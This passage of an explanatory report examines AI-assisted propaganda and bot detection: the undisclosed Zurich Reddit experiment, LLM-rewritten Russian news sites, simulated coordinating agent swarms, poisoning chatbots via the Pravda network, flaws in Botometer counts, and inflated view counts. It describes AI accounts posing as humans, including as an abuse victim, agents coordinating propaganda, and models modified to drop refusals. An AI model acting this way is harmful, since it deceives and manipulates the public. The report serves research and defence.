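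The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Their rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project morally and legally wrong. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needed to know what malicious operators could do. Realism is a reason not to warn people in advance, but it does not explain why an account posed as a victim of sexual violence. The university's ethics committee had recommended informing participants as far as possible and following the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

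### A propaganda site before and after AI

Neither case shows how much AI adds to an existing operation. The best evidence of that comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after it switched methods on or about 20 September 2023. Until then, its operators copied articles from other outlets, mostly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the name of the source. Afterwards, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Notes left in the published text revealed some of the instructions, such as a request for a cynical tone about NATO and the US government. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help decide which to use.

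The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before it. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Individual articles also mixed more topics on average. The researchers estimated how each article's text was divided among 28 topics and calculated its entropy, which is higher when the text is spread across more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

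Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish far more without an obvious loss of quality, but it didn't make the articles more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site at the same time.

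Similar sites later appeared in French. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets as part of the pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516. They found traces of prompts on 50 of the sites. One article, about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, still contained the model's checklist of ten instructions and its report on how it had followed each one. The instructions included rewriting the source article in French, removing references to other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents and writing positively about Vladimir Putin.

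In the wider collection, about 11% of sentences in the propaganda articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in articles from the French mainstream press. This difference is consistent with the instructions to remove other sources. The count of 50 sites is approximate because the researchers used a single AI model to find the traces and did not check its results against human judgement.

They also tried to identify the model that had written the articles. Their test relies on the fact that language models tend to change AI-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. Insikt Group, part of the security company Recorded Future, had earlier attributed the articles to Meta's Llama 3 models. The results were consistent with that, but the pattern was even stronger for a model from the French company Mistral, so the test can't show which model the operators used. If they did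 use Llama 3 on their own machines, as Insikt Group believes, no AI company could have stopped them by closing an account. Some of the versions that Insikt Group named have also been modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests, so they would not produce the refusals that exposed fox8.

### AI swarms

In fox8 and on the Russian sites, people planned the campaign and AI did the writing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI could take over much of the planning as well. The article appeared in *Science*, and its 22 authors include Menczer and Kunst. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

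- keep lasting identities and memories,
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses,
- operate with minimal human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting or following someone, rather than only producing text on request. Schroeder and colleagues name five capabilities that make agents useful for influence campaigns, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

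| Capability | Documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating without central command | Agents have coordinated in small simulations | One operator runs thousands of self-organising personas on a real platform |
| Finding communities and tailoring messages to them | Models have tailored replies to individual Reddit users | Agents map whole networks and infiltrate vulnerable groups |
| Passing as human | Accounts in fox8 and the Zurich experiment did so | Whole networks avoid the similarities in timing and behaviour that reveal coordination |
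| Improving through trial and error | Human organisers adjust campaigns after seeing which posts do well | Agents run millions of small tests and spread the best versions at once |
| Staying active around the clock | Bots have long been able to post at any hour | Personas settle into a community and gradually change its language and identity |

The best-known evidence of coordination comes from *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025), which simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In the simplest version, the campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most elaborate, they regularly discussed results and agreed on a strategy.

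Knowing their teammates helped the campaign agents almost as much as planning together did. They made 82% of their reposts from one another's posts in the simplest version, 96% when they knew their teammates and 94% when they also planned. Ordinary agents reposted each campaign post an average of 0.75 times, 1.02 times and 1.19 times in those three versions. But the campaign attracted no more comments and did not reach a more varied audience.

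*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the University of Southern California's account of the work, describes the agents as coordinating without human direction. That is true of their tactics, but the researchers set the goal and chose what each agent knew. They ran each version only three times, and the "ordinary users" were language models, which may be easier or harder to influence than people.

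A network of accounts can show people a message more often than a single account can, so its success may come from the extra exposure rather than from the number of apparent speakers. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) held exposure equal and found no reliable advantage for many sources over one. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), the model running a campaign sometimes declined to argue for its assigned position when the evidence was strongly against that position, so an operator can't assume that an agent will promote whatever it is told to. Both papers used simulated audiences of AI agents, and people may respond differently to a crowd.

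The clearest accounts from outside the laboratory describe large human organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish a progress report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on the organisation's own computers. These are an operator's claims to superiors and may be inflated, but they describe extensive human involvement rather than minimal oversight.

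Operators are automating parts of the work. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a group of accounts that probably came from China asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* describes a network of 200,000 accounts, of which X said 200 had posted about American AI data centres. Size alone doesn't make a network a swarm, because it doesn't show whether the accounts make their own decisions. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) notes that at least one security company argues that swarms already exist, but the campaigns that investigators have described in detail do not meet the full definition.

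### Text written for machines

Some propaganda may be meant for AI systems rather than people. Language models are trained on text from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before answering. Someone who floods the web with a false story might get it into a model's training data or the search results a chatbot summarises. Schroeder and colleagues call the attempt to influence training "LLM grooming" (LLM is short for "large language model").

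Schroeder and colleagues' main example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish the same articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, so the researchers infer that they are intended mainly for software that gathers text for AI. That is a reasonable guess about motive, but a badly run operation that rewards staff for the number of articles they publish could also produce sites like these.

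Evidence about the effect on chatbots is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers to questions about them. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Those references came mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the likely cause was this lack of reliable information, not grooming.

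The difference between a third and 5% depends heavily on which questions the testers asked. Neither test measured whether Pravda articles had changed a model during training. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a chatbot may pick up propaganda when it searches for a topic with little other coverage. Schroeder and colleagues go further, saying that false stories become fixed in models at the next round of training. If the narrower claim is right, reliable coverage of an obscure rumour could displace the propaganda from a chatbot's search results without changing the model.

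### Whether cheaper writing matters much

Sceptics reply that writing was never the main obstacle. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that false stories were plentiful before ChatGPT, and that most people see few of them because they mainly use established news sources. On this view, an operator who can write ten times as much still has to find readers and earn their trust.

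OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Six different X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap that large, although six tweets are not a controlled experiment.

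Other campaigns in the report reached readers through established outlets. One defended an alleged cult leader in a legal case in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but Argentine regional news sites published some of its articles. Another, which probably originated in Russia, placed commentary on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles.

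In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. OpenAI rated its impact 5 on a six-point scale, and it was the first campaign the company had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, but much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so the operators may have used other models for the rest of the work.

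Schroeder and colleagues attribute the Internet Research Agency's limited effect partly to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI could overcome. But they also note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content in 2016. That looks more like a distribution problem, since more tweets from the same accounts might have reached only the same 1%.

The sceptical argument is convincing for articles and posts that still need to find an audience. It is weaker for conversation, because a reply reaches at least the person it answers, even if the account has no followers. In the Zurich experiment, the AI accounts found readers by answering people who had asked for arguments. An operator who wants to reach a million people this way needs an enormous number of replies, so the cost of writing does become a limit.

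## How bots are detected and how far the counts can be trusted

A platform can see the phone number, device and internet address behind an account. Outside researchers usually see only the profile, the posts and the connections to other accounts, so they have to infer automation from behaviour. They can assess each account separately by how closely it resembles known bots, or look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent.

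### From labelled accounts to a bot score

To judge accounts one at a time, researchers start with accounts that somebody has already labelled "bot" or "human". Software converts each account into a list of numbers called features, such as its age, number of followers and posts per day. A classifier, a program that learns from examples, then finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups and gives each new account a bot score. To count bots, researchers choose a threshold score and treat every account above it as a bot.

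Botometer, developed at Indiana University, was for years the most popular tool of this kind in social science. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) presented its first version, released in May 2014, which used more than 1,000 features. These included an account's tweeting rate, the popularity of its contacts, and the grammar and emotional tone of its posts. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort accounts through a series of yes-or-no questions. An account's score is higher when more trees classify it as a bot.

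Botometer scores accounts from 0 to 1, and researchers choose the threshold above which they count an account as a bot. A Pew Research Center team used 0.43, while Keller and Klinger, who studied the followers of German political parties, used 0.76. Botometer's website advised against treating any fixed score as the border between bots and humans, but many studies did so.

A classifier also needs enough activity from an account to label it consistently. Ng and her colleagues found that an account's classification becomes stable after about 10 days of data or 20 posts, though a stable label can still be wrong. With less data, the label may change simply because the account has posted a few more times, which is another problem with defining cyborgs as accounts whose labels flip.

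### Why a good classifier can give a bad count

Suppose a researcher examines 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots. The classifier catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bots** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **Humans** | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged accounts (48.6%) are bots, and the apparent share of bots is 9.25%, nearly double the true 5%. The classifier wrongly flags only a small share of humans, but there are 19 humans for every bot, so the wrongly flagged humans outnumber the correctly flagged bots.

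The same classifier would look excellent in a laboratory test with 5,000 bots and 5,000 humans, because it would flag 4,500 bots and 250 humans, and about 95% of its flags would be right. In a population of 10,000 people and no bots, it would still flag 500 accounts, and a careless researcher would report that 5% of the accounts were bots.

A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the count. The true share of bots equals the flagged share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the example, that is (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5%. But the result is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the researcher believes the classifier wrongly flags 3% of humans when it actually flags 5%, the estimate rises to 7.2%. The error rates therefore have to be measured in the population under study, and most of the argument about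 Botometer is over how poorly its error rates carry over from one population to another.

### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify: the official accounts of German and American national politicians; bots, most of which described themselves as bots; and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled and used to train it. They requested scores every day for three months in 2019 and obtained 374,724 scores for 4,134 accounts.

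One common measure of a classifier is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Botometer achieved 0.85 on the combined data, compared with 0.94 in its developers' tests. It did much better at separating American politicians from bots (0.93) than German politicians from German bots (0.76), although the German comparison included only 27 bots.

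Because this measure ignores how rare bots are, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also resampled their data so that bots made up 15% of the accounts, a published estimate for Twitter as a whole. At the 0.76 threshold, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. These figures imply that Botometer would have flagged about 5% of the accounts, a third of the true share. A strict threshold can thus undercount bots even when many of the accounts it flags are human. When the researchers combined the German politicians with the mostly English-language bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

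The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2% of the self-described bots had scores on both sides of the 0.76 threshold, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. A study that collected scores on one day might get a different list of bots a week later.

Botometer's developers had already tried to allow for the rarity of bots. Since its third version, the tool has also given a "complete automation probability", which combines the score with an assumption that 15% of accounts are bots. But using a threshold of 0.25 from an earlier study, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that 45% of the accounts it flagged were human and that it missed 71% of bots.

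The developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts. The developers also released a fourth version of Botometer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it performed better overall but argue that it still had too little training data in languages other than English.

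Some independent evidence supports Botometer. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites a test in which the second version caught over 90% of the bots in most collections, including 99.37% of one group of 3,320 spam bots. But these figures measure only the share of bots caught, and a tool that catches nearly every bot can still overcount them if it flags too many people.

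### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, took the criticism further by examining accounts that Botometer flagged in real studies. Keller and Klinger had reported that bots made up 9.9% of German parties' followers during the 2017 election campaign. Keller and Klinger did not share their list, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the method in May 2019 on 521,991 followers. The method classified 51.8% of them as bots at the same threshold of 0.76, and 67% at the more usual threshold of 0.5.

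They then took every 2,500th account from the list of "bots", 109 in all, and examined its posts, timing, software and conversations. They judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including one belonging to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score near the maximum. Ng recommends using 20 posts, far more than these accounts had.

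The second check used a list of accounts that Adam Dunn and colleagues had shared from a study of tweets about vaccines. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of the flagged accounts, 11 of which had since disappeared. They found that people ran 116 of the remaining 121 without any sign of automation. These people included paediatricians, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations. The other five accounts used some automation, for purposes such as posting job advertisements, but none of the five was trying to spread hostile claims about vaccines.

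Two other teams that checked Botometer's results by hand also found that it mislabeled accounts as bots. In a study of tweets about masks, Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts, but the researchers found no bots among the 500. In another study, it flagged 68 of 675 accounts, only one of which was automated.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting bots with a classifier is circular. Minimizing a classifier's errors requires an estimate of how common bots are, as well as information about each account. Suppose an account's features are ten times as common among bots as among humans. The probability that it is a bot is 91% if half of all accounts are bots, 64% if 15% are, and 34% if 5% are. Choosing a threshold therefore means assuming how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Even the 15% that Botometer assumes when calculating its automation probability came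 from an earlier version of Botometer, without manual checks.

The argument is sound for raw counts but doesn't rule out every estimate, because a researcher can hand-check samples of flagged and unflagged accounts, measure the error rates and correct the count. Few of these studies did this.

Some of Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusions go too far. They say that the best guess for the number of social bots among the German parties' followers is zero. But finding none in 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% (roughly 7,000) of the 270,572 flagged accounts being bots. They examined no accounts that Botometer had rated as human, where well-disguised bots would be. They also could not examine the 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample, and deleted accounts may well include a higher share of bots than surviving ones.

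They also wrote in 2022 that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot that posed as a person to manipulate opinion. The Russian bot farm that American authorities exposed two years later is such an example. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Digital occupation* (2025) identified 3,634 automated accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda on Telegram channels used in occupied parts of Ukraine. Malicious social bots therefore exist, but this does not make the older counts any more reliable.

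The two sides now give fairly similar advice. *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* (2023), a guide by members of the Botometer team, recommends that researchers who need high accuracy label bots and humans in their own data and train a classifier on them. It presents Botometer as a good second choice when that isn't feasible. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend much the same, along with manual checks of every flagged account, or of a proper sample when there are too many to check.

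### What the classifiers learned

In published tests, many classifiers get almost everything right on the standard collections of labelled accounts, but Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that very simple rules do nearly as well. On one of the most widely used collections, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy, almost matching a complex neural network.

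In one collection, bots could be told from humans by checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier Italian project on natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes, so the word reflected how researchers had found the humans, not whether an account was automated. In another collection, checking whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published result. The check worked partly because the labelling procedure had automatically counted verified accounts as human.

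If these rules reflected real differences between bots and people, they would also work on other collections. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on each collection and tested it on the others, and most of the results were no better than guessing. Training on all but one collection and testing on the one left out was usually little better. The exceptions were mostly collections that shared data or came from the same research group. The main tests used only four basic features, such as the number of followers, which could have weakened the classifiers, but the results were similar with all the features that each pair of collections had in common.

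Gallwitz and Kreil noticed that Botometer rated 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, Botometer's good result for American politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, which took place in the same months, shows little about how well it classifies accounts outside its training data.

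Two tools can agree on the number of bots while disagreeing about which accounts are bots. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) checked Botometer against another tool, Bot Sentinel. Botometer classified 25.29% of the accounts as bots and Bot Sentinel 26.53%, which the paper took as support for its estimate. But the tools gave the same label to only 61.93% of accounts. If each tool had picked about a quarter of the accounts at random, they would have agreed on about 61.6%, because neither would have picked most of the accounts. Bot Sentinel also looks for inappropriate behaviour more generally, so it is a poor check on a count of automated accounts.

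### How well people recognise bots

Most of these collections rely on the judgement of researchers or paid workers, who label the accounts. Hays and colleagues report that labellers tend to agree with one another, but people can agree because they share the same mistaken idea of what a bot looks like. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that labellers relied on weak clues such as a missing profile picture, digits in the username or a large number of retweets. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite earlier research in which crowds of paid workers failed to recognise the more complex bots. They expect experienced researchers to do better if they use a classifier and examine each account closely, though this is too slow for millions of accounts.

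Hays and colleagues also cite two studies that found people systematically tend to take accounts with opposing opinions for bots. One is *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2021). This bias can affect classifiers too. If most of the people labelling a dataset lean one way politically, they will more often label accounts on the other side as bots, and the classifier will learn to treat those accounts' opinions or vocabulary as a sign of automation.

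Language models have made bots harder for both people and software to detect, as the fox8 botnet and the Zurich experiment showed. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained detectors on their own imitations of users, and these detectors beat existing ones. But given what Hays and colleagues found, that advantage may not hold against an operator who uses a different model or different instructions.

Researchers can improve on a weak detector by combining many posts from the same account. For example, a test that flags 60% of AI-written messages and 40% of human ones is nearly useless on a single message. But if researchers test 50 messages from each account and flag the account when more than half are flagged, they will catch about 90% of AI accounts and wrongly flag about 6% of people. This calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, because the test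 will repeatedly flag a person who writes in a flat, formal style. Even if the mistakes were independent, the error rates would be about the same as in the example of 10,000 accounts, so if few accounts use AI, about half of the flagged accounts would still be human.

### Looking for accounts that act together

Coordination detection compares accounts with one another instead of assessing whether each one looks human. Researchers choose a kind of behaviour, such as posting a particular link, using the same wording or retweeting within seconds of one another, and measure how similar each pair of accounts is. They connect the pairs that are more similar than expected by chance and examine the resulting clusters. Researchers discovered the *Star Wars* botnet through shared patterns of this kind.

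Timing can be strong evidence that two accounts are connected. If two unconnected accounts each post 20 times a day at random moments, a given post by one has about a 0.5% chance of falling within ten seconds of a post by the other. That would happen about once every ten days, so two accounts that coincide 15 times a day almost certainly have something in common.

Accounts may behave alike for innocent reasons. Football fans all post when their team scores, and supporters of a party share the same article when it comes out. Even rare coincidences produce matches, because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance would connect about 50 of those pairs. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold for similarity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser consider group methods promising but warn that an arbitrary similarity threshold can mislead in the same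 way as an arbitrary threshold for bot scores.

A cluster of accounts is evidence of coordination, but investigators need further evidence to show that the accounts are automated or deceptive. Operators can adapt by varying the timing and wording of their posts. A shared purpose is harder to hide, because a network that promotes one website must eventually link to it, as the fox8 accounts did.

### The loss of Twitter data

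All these methods need large amounts of data. Until 2023, Twitter let researchers request posts and profiles in bulk for free through its API (application programming interface, a service that lets outside software retrieve data). It then ended free access and charged more than most academics could afford. Botometer had relied on the API to collect each account's recent tweets, so it could no longer score new activity.

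The change also made old results harder to check. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had requested data on thousands of accounts every day for three months, and Gallwitz and Kreil had downloaded the followers of seven parties. Few independent researchers could now afford to repeat either study on X. Much of the published evidence on bots therefore describes Twitter before 2023, and knowledge of current activity increasingly comes from the platforms and companies that sell monitoring services.

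Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act was meant to help by giving researchers a right to public data from large platforms and, under certain conditions, to internal data. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, writes that the procedures are often slow, that platforms frequently refuse requests, and that the system serves planned research projects. It is of little use for studying what bots did a few days ago, as became obvious in October 2026.

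### The Yandex episode

Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex on 8, 9 and 11 October 2026, disrupting search, taxis, payments and other services. Within a day of the third strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Germany's Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts had a combined 6.3 million views, according to *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, an analysis by Graphika, a company that maps online communities.

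Politicians immediately took up the claim. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told a conference in Warsaw on 12 October that it was "a little easier to breathe" on social media because there were fewer bots (Allnutt, 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*). The Polish minister who coordinates the security services said the services had told him of a radical decline in Russian bot activity, but he published no data.

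The most-cited chart came from Cloudflare, which protects websites and publishes internet traffic statistics. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to about 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but the traffic came mostly from Yandex's search crawlers, which stopped because their data centres had stopped. The chart did not count social media accounts, so the claim was based on the old confusion between two meanings of "bot". One version, with 674,000 views, placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart with a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about the party.

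Other charts had different faults. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted one showing activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then 56%. It named neither a platform nor a source, but the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim. Other users pointed to a drop in posts on X containing phrases such as "Free Palestine". According to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026), researchers objected that some of these graphs included an unfinished day, which makes any activity seem to fall.

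Graphika checked the claims against its own data. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total had moved by as much as 38% during the previous 11 weeks. None of the Western communities in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. These figures rule out the collapse that the posts described, but the loss of a few bots would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

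Other monitors agreed. Poland's state research network NASK saw no significant decrease among disinformation accounts between 30 September and 11 October (Fornusek, 2026, *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops*). Roman Osadchuk of the monitoring company LetsData told Fornusek that comments and posts by both bots and real users had dipped moderately that weekend, but he considered this a coincidence. LetsData also found that Russia-linked networks had kept their usual weekly rhythm, and that one of them was now promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*).

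The evidence is less clear for Ukrainian and Russian-speaking audiences, although Graphika saw the clearest declines there. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, a government body, studied suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram across 26 topics, and the Ukrainian news site Texty summarised the centre's findings in *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*. Messages from these accounts fell by 83.6% on 8 October and by 42.6% on 12 October. After the first fall, they rose above their level before the strikes within two or three days. The centre saw no sharp fall after the strike of 9 October, which only partly damaged its target, and suggests that the size of the effect depends on the damage.

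That is plausible, but the data cover only seven days, from 6 to 12 October, which is too short a period to show how often such falls happen without a strike. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a second Ukrainian study, by CAT-UA, which found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on 8 and 11 October on three of the five topics it tracked. The two studies agree about 8 October but less so about 11 October, when the centre counted more messages than before the strikes. Even a real fall might not involve bots, because the outages also affected ordinary Russians and human propagandists who depend on Yandex's services. To separate these explanations, researchers would need several months of data and a comparison with ordinary accounts in the same places.

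## How fake activity gets false stories into people's feeds

Even an accurate count of bots would not show how many people see their posts. Most fake accounts have few real followers, so their operators depend on the platform's features to find an audience: post rankings, trending topics, public counts of likes and views, and replies under popular posts. These features use activity as a sign of what interests people, and fake accounts can supply that activity.

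### Ranking and trending lists

Ranking software estimates how likely a person is to respond to each post and puts the posts with the highest estimates near the top of their feed. It bases these estimates partly on how other people have already responded. An operator can therefore publish a false story from one account and have other accounts like, repost and reply to it within minutes. If the software fails to filter out this activity, it shows the story to more people. Some of them respond because the story angers or amuses them, and these genuine responses can keep the story spreading after the operator's accounts have stopped. People who see the story in their feed can see how many likes it has, but they have no practical way to find out where the first ones came from.

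Menczer reports in *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* that his group at Indiana University found campaigns that publish a message from one account and then have others like and unlike it hundreds of times in a short period. Unliking keeps the visible total believable, while each new like may count as fresh activity in the ranking. The group also found accounts that published tens or hundreds of thousands of posts in a single day. Operators can delete all of this afterwards to avoid detection. The researchers could observe the activity, but only the platform has the data to show how many more people saw the posts because of it.

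Trending lists generally reward a sudden rise in mentions more than a high total, because otherwise the same few subjects would fill them every day. A phrase that jumps from 10 mentions an hour to 2,000 can rank above a football club that gets 20,000 every hour. This makes the lists easy to manipulate, since accounts have to work together only briefly. Attackers in Turkey broke into real people's accounts and used each one for just a few minutes at a time to push keywords onto Twitter's list. Users then saw those keywords next to real topics, with nothing to show how they got there. Anyone who posts to ask what such a keyword means, or to complain about it, adds a genuine mention.

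### Inflated view counts before the 2026 midterms

View or like counts can help an operator even if they don't affect ranking, because everyone who comes across the post sees them. A Russian campaign before the American congressional elections of 3 November 2026 shows that these counts can mean very little.

In early September, fabricated videos began appearing on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities seemed to attack the Democratic Party. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of them, which carried CNN's logo and the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. At least eight posts on 11 and 12 September contained two videos each, and every video ended with a request to share it. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, traced the posts to a network it calls Matryoshka,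 which other researchers call Operation Overload.

On 16 October, Bloomberg reported that the operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate view counts on the fake videos (quoted in Political Wire, *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). Bloomberg found that a clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped rising, and that the posts drew almost no likes or reposts (summarised in Meduza, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote*, 2026).

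The sudden stop is the strongest sign that the views were fake. If X's ranking algorithm had begun to recommend the clips, real viewers would have kept arriving after the bots had finished. A count that climbs quickly to a certain level and then freezes looks more like the result of someone buying a set number of views. Buying 200,000 views would cost about €13 at the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid on X in 2025. The shortage of reposts is weaker evidence, because most people who see a post don't repost it.

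X counted the bots' views, so anyone who came across a clip saw an apparently popular video. But few people may have seen those counts, and the operators may have had other audiences in mind. *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), notes that the network also contacts researchers and fact-checkers directly, probably to distract them or to get them to write about its videos. Large view counts would help with that. The operators could also use them to impress whoever pays for the campaign, though there is no direct evidence of that motive here.

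The same network's posts about the Swedish elections had similar figures. According to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, individual posts received between 133,000 and 211,000 views but only 263 to 397 reposts. The organisation judged that fake accounts probably produced a substantial share of this apparent reach and that real engagement was limited.

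Clumsy manipulation sometimes shows in the engagement counts. Odessa Journal, citing ISD, describes TikTok videos by the network that had ten times more likes than views, although a person normally has to see a video before liking it. Fake amplification can also fail to produce many views. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found signs of it on videos alleging fraud in that year's American election, yet none of them had passed 7,000 views. When fake accounts may have contributed to a view count, it is poor evidence of exposure, because it can greatly exaggerate how many people saw a post and researchers outside the platform can't subtract the false views.

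### Replies, mentions and paid check marks

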